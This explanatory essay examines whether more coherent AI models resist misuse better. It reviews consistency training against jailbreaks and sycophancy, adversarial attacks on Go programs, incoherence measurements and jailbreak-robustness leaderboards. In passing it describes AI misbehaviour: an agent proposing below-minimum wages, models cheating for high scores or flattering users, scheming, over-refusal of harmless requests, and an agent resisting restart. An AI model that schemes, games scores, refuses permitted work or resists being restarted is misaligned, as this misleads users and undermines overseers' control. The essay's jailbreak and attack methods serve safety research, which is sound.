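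Project Vend's second phase produced smaller examples. After a report of shoplifting, the agent offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. It and its chief executive also agreed to a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids. They dropped both ideas when employees objected. The mistakes came from gaps in legal knowledge or a failure to check the law, not from pressure through repeated requests, and a coherent agent with the same gaps could have made them too.

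The first phase offers the most direct comparison between losing money and harming people. The employees who talked the agent into discounts and free goods also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, but it refused. These were informal attempts by a company's own staff, and a determined attacker might have done better. Still, Anthropic had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and had not trained it to run a shop, so an agent's financial losses are weak evidence of what it would help a criminal do.

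## Whether greater coherence makes misuse harder

If attackers can steer benign systems because those systems are incoherent, making a system more coherent should make more attacks fail. Researchers can test this with consistency training, which trains a model to answer a disguised or slanted prompt the same way it answers the plain one.

The method treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, like choosing a different disease programme when the description counts deaths instead of survivors. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the condition as

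*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

where *x* is a prompt, *g*(*x*) is the same prompt with something irrelevant added, and *f* gives the model's answer. A model also violates the condition when it changes a factual answer to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, which is called sycophancy. Researchers usually study the two faults together, because the same training can be used on both.

### How the training works

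Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions of the method. The simpler one matches answers:

1. The developer takes a harmful request in plain words and makes several disguised versions of it.
2. The model answers the plain request, and the developer records the answer.
3. The developer keeps only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one.
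4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the recorded refusal to the disguised version.

Nobody has to write the refusals by hand. If the developer changes the rules about what to refuse, the model can produce a new set of answers.

The other version matches internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Training reduces the average squared difference between the numbers for the two prompts:

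difference = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*ₜ,ₗ(disguised) − *h*⁰ₜ,ₗ(plain)‖²

Here *t* is a position in the text, *l* is a layer, and *h*⁰ is the activity of the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the words that both prompts share at the end, because the disguise has no counterpart in the plain prompt. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied the activity directly from one prompt to the other in a small model. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

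Matching recorded answers has a weakness. The model practises on text it wrote after the plain prompt, and never on what it tends to write after the disguised one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own answer to the disguised prompt during training. A frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each word:

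penalty = log *p*(word | disguised prompt) − log *p*⁰(word | plain prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the words already written. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its answer, while the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The penalty is log 500, or about 6.2, so training makes that opening much less likely. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives it 0.9, the penalty is about −1.1, and "Sorry" becomes more likely. This training is called on-policy because the model learns from its own current behaviour.

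### Attack success before and after

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models, each on 830 to 1,330 pairs made from a standard collection of harmful requests. They then tested the models on other collections, using some disguises from the training and some new ones. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of these harmless requests that the model answered.

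| Model | Before training | After matching answers | After matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54% / 95% | 2% / 92% | 17% / 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 93% | 4% / 91% | 14% / 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% / 98% | 34% / 92% | 72% / 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% / 97% | 11% / 89% | 56% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% / 98% | 3% / 73% | 52% / 95% |

Matching answers prevented far more attacks, but Gemini, which ran without reasoning, began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Ordinary users would notice a smaller change, because few of their requests look like jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit needless refusals, and they expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce them.

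Han and colleagues used a harder test. They trained three open models on 100 harmful requests with role-play disguises, and tested them on other requests. Attacks prepared in advance succeeded 32 to 38 per cent of the time before training and at most 4 per cent afterwards, with either recorded answers or on-policy training. Then they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. They also checked what the defended models could still do:

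| Model and training | Requests the attacker got answered | Hard science questions | Maths problems | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B, recorded answers | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, recorded answers | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
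| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b, recorded answers | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

The on-policy results are strong evidence of protection against this attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 40 attempts at each request would have got answers to about a third of the requests. With 83 requests, though, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent of requests answered.

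The models lost more capability than the paper's title suggests. On-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's science score by 19 percentage points and its maths score by 22. When trained on recorded answers, gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack, but it could do little else and was of no use to anyone, including an attacker. Its science score was well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

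Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found much less protection in a third study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained five open models and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. Matching the models' answers left the average success rate of attacks almost unchanged, moving it from 35 to 36 per cent on one collection and from 23 to 25 on another, while the third stayed at 23. The only version that clearly helped matched the models' attention, meaning which earlier words a model draws on at each step. It lowered the average from 35 to 27 per cent on one collection and from 23 to 16 on another. But it made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable, raising the success rate of attacks on that model from 2 to 6 per cent before training to 22 to 27 per cent afterwards.

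Two of these models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, were also in Irpan and colleagues' experiment, where the same answer-matching method worked well. Gautam and colleagues used fewer training requests, between 65 and 175 per model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Neither difference fully explains the different results, because Han and colleagues also adjusted only added weights and used just 100 requests. However, Han and colleagues went through their examples several times and tested on the same family of disguises they had trained on. Protection may depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training.

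### Attacks that the training did not cover

Attackers can use disguises the developer never thought of, so it matters whether training against one weakness also protects against others. Gautam and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 3 27B against one weakness and measuring others, including its vulnerability to prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

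| Training | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Jailbreak success | Increase in compliance from prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 52 points |
| Against jailbreaks, by matching answers | 0.42 | 51% | 34 points |
| Against sycophancy, by matching activity in one part of each layer | 0.04 | 47% | 34 points |

Some protection carried over, but in an odd pattern. Training against jailbreaks reduced two other weaknesses but not jailbreaks. Training against sycophancy almost eliminated it but left the model about as easy to jailbreak as before. In training directly on prefill attacks, matching answers completely removed the attacks' effect, while the original activity-matching method left the models more exposed. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model made consistent in one respect will be consistent in another.

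### Whether consistency is what protects

The successful experiments support part of the misuse argument. Before training, the models refused the plain requests but complied with the disguised ones. After training, they began to refuse the disguised requests too, although the training gave them no new facts about who was asking or what the answer was for. The main reason they complied before therefore cannot have been that they didn't know the attacker's identity or purpose.

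It is less clear that the models became more coherent. If Gemini had learned to ignore a disguise, it would still answer harmless requests written in the same style. It answered 98 per cent of them before training and 73 per cent after, which suggests that it had partly learned to treat the style itself as a sign of danger. That would replace one kind of framing dependence with another. General caution explains some of the drop, because Gemini also refused more harmless requests that contained alarming words. Pres and colleagues warn of an extreme case, a model that never contradicts itself because it is too cautious to say anything useful.

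The protection also does not depend on the model copying its own answers. Irpan and colleagues trained some models on refusals written by an older model. This cut attack success on Gemma 3 4B to 4 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when the model learned from its own refusals, although on Gemini the older refusals did slightly worse. Ordinary refusal training that includes disguised requests may therefore have much of the same effect. The grammar experiment described earlier supports this, since training on more varied examples stopped most of those attacks.

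Internal similarity does not seem to be the explanation either. In one of the sycophancy experiments, training a model to match its answers on the two prompts made those answers more consistent but made its internal activity less alike. Across the five Google models, training directly for similar internal activity gave weaker protection against jailbreaks than training for matching answers.

### When the plain answer is the wrong one

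Consistency training takes the answer to the plain prompt as the standard, so what it achieves depends on that answer:

| | The model refuses the plain harmful request | The model helps with the plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Its answer is the same in every disguise** | Rewording gains an attacker nothing | Anyone can get help by asking |
| **Its answer changes with the disguise** | Jailbreaks work, and consistency training can stop them | Some wordings get a refusal, and consistency training can remove those refusals |

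The training moves a model from the bottom row to the top in both columns, which makes it safer in the left column and more dangerous in the right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only pairs in which the plain answer was a refusal. This filter relies on a judgment about which answers are harmful, which consistency cannot provide.

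Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show what can happen without such a filter. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was cheating on tasks to get a high score. Another was confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum. These are the average changes for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues had used:

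| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating for a high score | −49 points | −55 points |
| Confirming wrong sums | +10 points | +19 points |

Matching activity consistently increased the fault, with only 2 of 20 training runs reducing it. The increase from matching answers was not statistically significant.

Africa and Mani suggest that the cheating was less stable than the sycophancy. The cheating varied from one answer to the next, so there was no single habit to reinforce, while the sycophancy followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation. The models were also already sycophantic on many of the plain prompts, so the recorded answers contained the fault that the training was supposed to remove. This probably explains why Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models, saw sycophancy fall.

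In a comparison of Llama models, the other kinds of consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in versions trained only to predict text, but had almost no effect on versions trained further for conversation. This is reassuring because most people use the conversational versions. However, the faulty models' average score for helping with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. None of that training was meant to affect refusals. Extra training of any kind might have weakened them, so the rise does not show that consistency caused it, but a developer would want to test refusals again afterwards.

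The choice of plain prompt also limits which attacks the method can address. A reworded request has a plain version that the model refuses. When an attacker splits a task into innocent parts, each part is already plain and the model answers it, so there is no refusal to copy. A developer could counter false credentials by training the model to ignore every claim to be a security tester, but the model would then ignore honest claims too.

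When an attacker makes a request in stages, whether coherence makes misuse harder depends on what the developer trains the model to be consistent with. A model that stays consistent with its earlier replies helps the attacker. Training the model to answer the last request as it would in a new conversation would make the attack harder, but it would also stop the model from using anything helpful from earlier in the conversation.

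### Coherence scores and resistance to attack

Refusing a request consistently, however it is disguised, is only one part of coherence. The argument that coherence makes misuse harder would have much more support if models with fewer preference cycles, or smaller losses to a Dutch book, also resisted attacks better. None of the consistency-training studies measured preference cycles or Dutch-book losses, and the studies that did measure them did not test whether the models resisted attacks.

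The nearest thing to a test uses sycophancy as a rough measure of inconsistency. Gautam and colleagues recorded how far each untrained model's answers to factual questions moved towards a wrong answer that the user suggested, as well as how often jailbreaks worked:

| Model | Shift towards the user's wrong answer | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 points | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 points | 49% |
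| Qwen3-4B | 38 points | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 points | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 points | 36% |

Across the five models, how easily a model is swayed is only weakly related to how easily it is jailbroken. If Qwen3-4B is excluded, the more easily swayed models are also easier to jailbreak, but five models are too few to settle the question. The training experiment on Gemma 3 27B is better evidence because it changed one kind of consistency and then measured the other. Training almost eliminated sycophancy, but jailbreaks worked about as well as before.

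Other comparisons count equally against the idea that coherence is a single quality. Larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, but they were not reliably better at refusing harmful requests in unusual grammatical forms. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most coherent stock forecasts of 15 models, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b, before any consistency training, answered 94 per cent of the requests from Han and colleagues' attacker. Because these are different models, the smaller one's result is little evidence of how the larger one would have done.

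To test properly whether coherence makes misuse harder, researchers would train one copy of a model to have coherent preferences about harmless things, such as flights or investments, and give a second copy an equal amount of unrelated training. After checking that both copies still refused plain harmful requests equally often, they would attack both with the same methods and number of attempts. If the first copy resisted better, coherence in general would be protective. If it did not, developers would have to work directly on making refusals consistent.

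### How coherence could make things worse

A system with bad aims is more dangerous if it pursues them consistently. Africa and Mani's results on sycophancy are a mild example. The more serious case is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers while working towards them. Africa and Mani did not test for scheming, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed, so on their account consistency training could strengthen it. An incoherent schemer might at least reveal its aims under some wordings of a prompt. The misuse argument, however, is about benign systems, so this worry applies only if the developer is wrong about the system's aims.

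A coherent system may still help anyone who asks, and one result suggests that training for steady behaviour can push a model in this direction. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its work, by matching its answers to calm ones. Before and after this training, they gave the model biographical facts about one of five notorious people, which can lead a model to adopt that person's views. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted ordinary human values. When the facts came after the question, training lowered the average score from 78 to 48. They think the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, and that this extended to playing the role. When the facts came before the question, training raised the score from 53 to 63, so the model's behaviour still depended on the order of the text.

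A more coherent system may be easier for an attacker to predict. Suppose an attack needs a model's help with 20 steps, and a single refusal would alert the model's operator. If the model helps with each step 90 per cent of the time, independently, the attacker gets through all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. If a disguise that works once always works, the attacker can test it on a minor request and then rely on it. Irpan and colleagues found signs that training a model to give matching answers makes its refusals more uniform, but none of these studies measured whether the attacks that still succeeded became more reliable.

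Predictability helps the developer too. If a model's answer does not vary with wording, testing one phrasing shows how it will respond to the others. Pres and colleagues propose training models to predict their own failures by writing prompts that would make them break a given rule. The developer could then use those prompts in training. Anyone who can download and retrain an open model could use the same method to find attacks, so the developer has the advantage only if they find and fix the weaknesses before release.

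## Whether the danger grows or shrinks with a system's power

Anyone who manages to steer a more powerful system can do more damage with it, but such a system may also be harder to steer. Some writers on AI have long expected advanced systems to lose their inconsistencies, because inconsistencies hurt performance. If they are right, the first premise of the misuse argument will stop being true at about the time systems become powerful enough to do serious damage.

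### Pressure towards coherence

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later developed it. As Bales reconstructs the argument, developers work hard to make systems competent, keep only the most capable ones, and use AI to improve the next generation. A system is less competent if it loses something to anyone who spots a cycle in its preferences. These efforts should therefore remove the cycles, until the system behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

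Bales doubts that the pressure goes so far. Company boards have to decide well to survive, yet many of them vote by majority, which can produce a cycle even when every director's preferences are transitive. A scoring rule that prefers whichever option wins on two criteria out of three can cycle in the same way. Democracies can cycle too, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Either these cycles do little harm in practice or the voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying expected utility theory than people do, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

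Bales presents these comparisons as only suggestive, and the comparison with boards may not extend to a public language model. A board's cycles may be harmless because the proposals it votes on come mostly from its own members and managers, and outsiders cannot set its agenda. A public language model, however, responds to anyone who sends it a prompt.

In the more substantial part of the reply, Bales compares what a system gains from immunity to exploitation with what it gives up to get it. A system gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that nobody will attempt, and the effort spent making its preferences coherent could have gone into, say, understanding finance, which would protect it against more common ways of losing money. Maximising expected utility over finely described situations also takes more computation than any system has. And an AI that designs its own successor may prefer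 not to make it coherent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor has to lack one of these preferences, and if it ranks A above C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits, but accepts the weaker claim that systems will become more coherent as they become more competent, particularly in situations that they often face and that carry a real threat of exploitation. Goldstein rejects even this weaker claim for language models, arguing that their incoherence comes from how they produce answers rather than from noise that more training could remove.

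Even if Bales's weaker claim is right, it is less reassuring about misuse than about money pumps, because different people bear the loss. When a trader exploits a shopping agent, the agent's owner loses money and has a reason to complain or buy another product. The harm from a jailbreak affects the developer only through lawsuits, regulation, bad publicity or conscience. Competition for customers should therefore remove costly cycles in an agent's purchases sooner than it fixes the agent's failures to refuse harmful requests.

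### Attackers less capable than their target

Experiments with the board game Go are the best evidence against relying on the idea that an advanced system is immune to any exploitation humans can carry out. Bales, citing Yudkowsky, considers this idea, which is a version of the view that only a cleverer opponent could exploit a very capable system.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. This program could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. With less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacking program learned to win more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than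 any human. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions before every move.

The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. An exploiter only needs to find one thing its target does badly, even if the target is better overall. Unlimited practice against a copy of the target is a good way to find it.

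KataGo plays to win throughout these games and can see the whole board, but it misjudges one kind of position. The result is evidence that a system with great average skill can still be exploited in the ordinary sense, as premise 5 of the misuse argument requires. Since the games don't show that KataGo's preferences are incoherent, they aren't evidence that such a system can have inconsistent preferences.

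Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's own developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. They also built a program around a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was to blame. Then they trained attackers against each defended program:

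| Defence | Positions the program searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, in a version from five months later | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

For comparison, KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level.

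The defences helped. After each of the nine rounds, the program beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95 per cent of games when it searched enough. More search also helped, cutting one attacker's win rate from 81 per cent at 512 positions to 4 per cent at 4,096. But there was always another attack, usually a variant of the same ring that was no harder for a person to handle. Training against jailbreaks has a similar limit, because it stops disguises that resemble the ones it covered but others can still work.

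A Go program should be easier to defend than a language model. The attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that defends itself better also plays better, whereas a language model that refuses more attacks may also refuse more honest users. However, commercial language models are harder to attack in one respect, because the company can limit how often anyone queries them and watch for suspicious patterns.

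### Whether larger models are more erratic

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected coherence to increase with intelligence, but in 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. This may be partly because it is hard to tell what an intelligent entity is trying to do.

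Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into a consistent part and a part that varies from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4. Its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

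Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They did not run every model on every test.

| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need more reasoning or more actions | Higher |
| Longer reasoning than usual on the same question | Higher |
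| A larger model, on easy questions | Lower |
| A larger model, on the hardest questions | Unchanged or higher, with a lot of noise |
| A larger allowance for reasoning | Slightly lower for most models |
| Averaging several answers | Lower |

The effect of length is clearer than the effect of size. Larger models made fewer errors, both consistent and inconsistent, but on the hardest questions the consistent errors declined faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks learned to aim for that point sooner than they learned to reach it without straying.

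*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that its presentation shifts between that definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results cannot establish anything about the models tested, because they would also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with those models.

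The objection about definitions is decisive here, because Hägele and colleagues measured unpredictability, and a predictable system can still be exploited. An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no variance, yet anyone can take its money through a series of trades. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts barely varied between attempts but were still open to a Dutch book.

Unpredictability matters to an attacker who repeats a request, but the attacker's chance of success depends on how often refusals fail, not on the share of failures that are random. A model that fails once in a million tries, always at random, scores 1 on this measure and is much safer than one that fails every time and scores 0. In the most relevant result, models' answers to open-ended questions about AI safety varied more when the models reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every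 time to a question about being disconnected. None of the tasks involved an attacker, and all of these models are now old.

### An erratic system as a tool

An erratic model might be of little use to a criminal. Suppose that an attack takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. On this view, a system too inconsistent to be trusted with a long task is also too inconsistent to do much harm, and the danger of misuse is greatest in systems that have outgrown the problem.

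The calculation assumes that the attacker has one run and cannot correct errors during it. An attacker who can start over needs about 194 runs on average. One who can check each step and repeat those that fail needs an average of only about 56 step attempts in total, because each step takes an average of 1/0.9 tries.

| Success rate per step | All 50 steps succeed in one run | Average number of attempts if the attacker repeats failed steps |
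|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 56 |
| 99% | 61% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 50 |

An attacker who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one can ask five times at each step and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent and each step is simply right or wrong, this raises the success rate per step from 90 to about 99.1 per cent, and the chance of completing all 50 steps from 0.5 to 65 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the principle on science questions, where averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They add that the method is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because it cannot go back and repeat an action.

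So unreliability gives some protection against attacks in which a mistake has consequences, such as a break-in where an error can set off an alarm. It gives very little protection against requests for code or information, which the attacker can test in private. Even with break-ins, an attacker may be content with a low success rate, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, where only a few intrusions succeeded.

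An attacker benefits most from a model that refuses inconsistently but does the work reliably. Ordinary commercial progress makes models more reliable, because paying customers also want 50-step tasks done properly. A jailbreak that works on many different requests lets the attacker get past the refusals once and then use all of that reliability. Whether more capable models are more dangerous in this respect therefore depends a good deal on how hard such jailbreaks are to find.

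### How hard current safeguards are to defeat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, searches for these "universal" jailbreaks so that developers can fix them. AISI has found at least one in every system it has tested, but the search is taking longer for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second.

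That fortyfold increase applies to biological misuse, which developers have concentrated on. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Results also varied widely between companies, with some of their latest models taking around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours.

Greater intelligence seems to have contributed little to the improvement in models' resistance to attack. Davies had seen no evidence that the improvement came mainly from models understanding the situation well enough to refuse whatever the wording, as some researchers had hoped. AISI and the company Gray Swan ran a contest in which people attacked many models. A model's score on hard science questions accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted. Davies credits the large gains to deliberate investment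 in extra training and in separate filters that watch the conversation. A filter can stop an attack without making the model's own preferences more coherent.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares what it costs to find a universal attack by random search against the leading models of four companies. The team, working for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had helped to design. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber).

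| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds, since the search found nothing.

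All four were their companies' flagship models at the time, so the spread is consistent with Davies's view that safeguards depend more on investment than on capability. Newer models are not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 no longer had the weaknesses on biology that experts found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 overall. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another. Protection against a given crime therefore depends on the weakest safeguards among the models capable of helping with it.

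The zeros in the table apply only to prepared attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and the Go attackers won by adapting in this way. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of December 2026.

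### Attackers with AI systems of their own

Being cleverer than its attackers may not protect a system from automated attacks. A person who could never outwit an advanced model may have a program that can try thousands of wordings and learn from the replies. Bales leaves open whether AI systems would exploit one another differently from how people exploit each other, but notes that an adversary with access to a system's code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

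An attacker's AI will usually be weaker than the target, because the companies with the strongest models keep them behind safeguards. The attacker has to use a model that anyone can download, or jailbreak a better one first. The Go results suggest that this handicap is smaller than it sounds, since a program that loses to amateurs beat KataGo.

Developers can run the same searches before release, and they have more computing power than attackers. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If language models are similar, a developer with enough computing power to find attacks would need relatively little more to train against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully secure. But the developer has to find every serious weakness, because an attacker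 needs only one.

A successful attack on an AI system also lets the attacker do more than it used to. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it, with their safeguards against hacking switched off for the test. The test did not measure how hard those safeguards are to defeat, but it indicates what someone who defeated them could do. If jailbreaks become 40 times harder to find but each one enables a far more damaging crime, the total risk may still rise.

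### Using incoherence against a rogue system

Goldstein sees an opportunity in the same weakness. If by 2040 language models outperform people at every task, control large resources throughout the economy, and begin to pursue goals that conflict with ours, people could use money pumps to drain those resources. Goldstein argues that this would work at first even if the models knew about the weakness, because they would still choose their answers in the same exploitable way.

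The plan works only if the rogue system keeps trading. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity might take what it wanted, or stop dealing with people who kept leaving it poorer. People must also control what is in the system's context, because a rogue model that ran its own software could record every past trade and refuse any offer that would complete a cycle of trades. The plan therefore looks most promising against a system that people still largely control, which they could stop in simpler ways.

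Goldstein suggests that models with short contexts may be safer, since stable preferences would have less time to form. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot threatened users in long ones. Short contexts make it harder for malicious users to draw a model into misbehavior by small steps, but easier for them to split a task into parts that the model never sees together. Goldstein also warns that an agent that exists only in one conversation might resist a restart, because its successor would not share its goals.

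Even if the plan worked, people probably could not keep such a weakness for their own use. Anyone who can make offers to a system can exploit a cycle in its preferences, and the system's opponents would include thieves as well as governments. Benign copies of the same model would also be exploitable, and they would presumably far outnumber the rogue ones. Developers could try to make the weakness depend on a secret, such as an unusual phrase that makes the system give in. But a phrase can leak, and an attacker with a copy of the model can search for other phrases that work.

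Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can change a model's weights, write its standing instructions and cut off its computing power. They can also build the system to accept a shutdown order only with a cryptographic key that nobody can feasibly guess. None of these advantages depends on the system having inconsistent preferences, and a perfectly coherent system could be built to require the same key.
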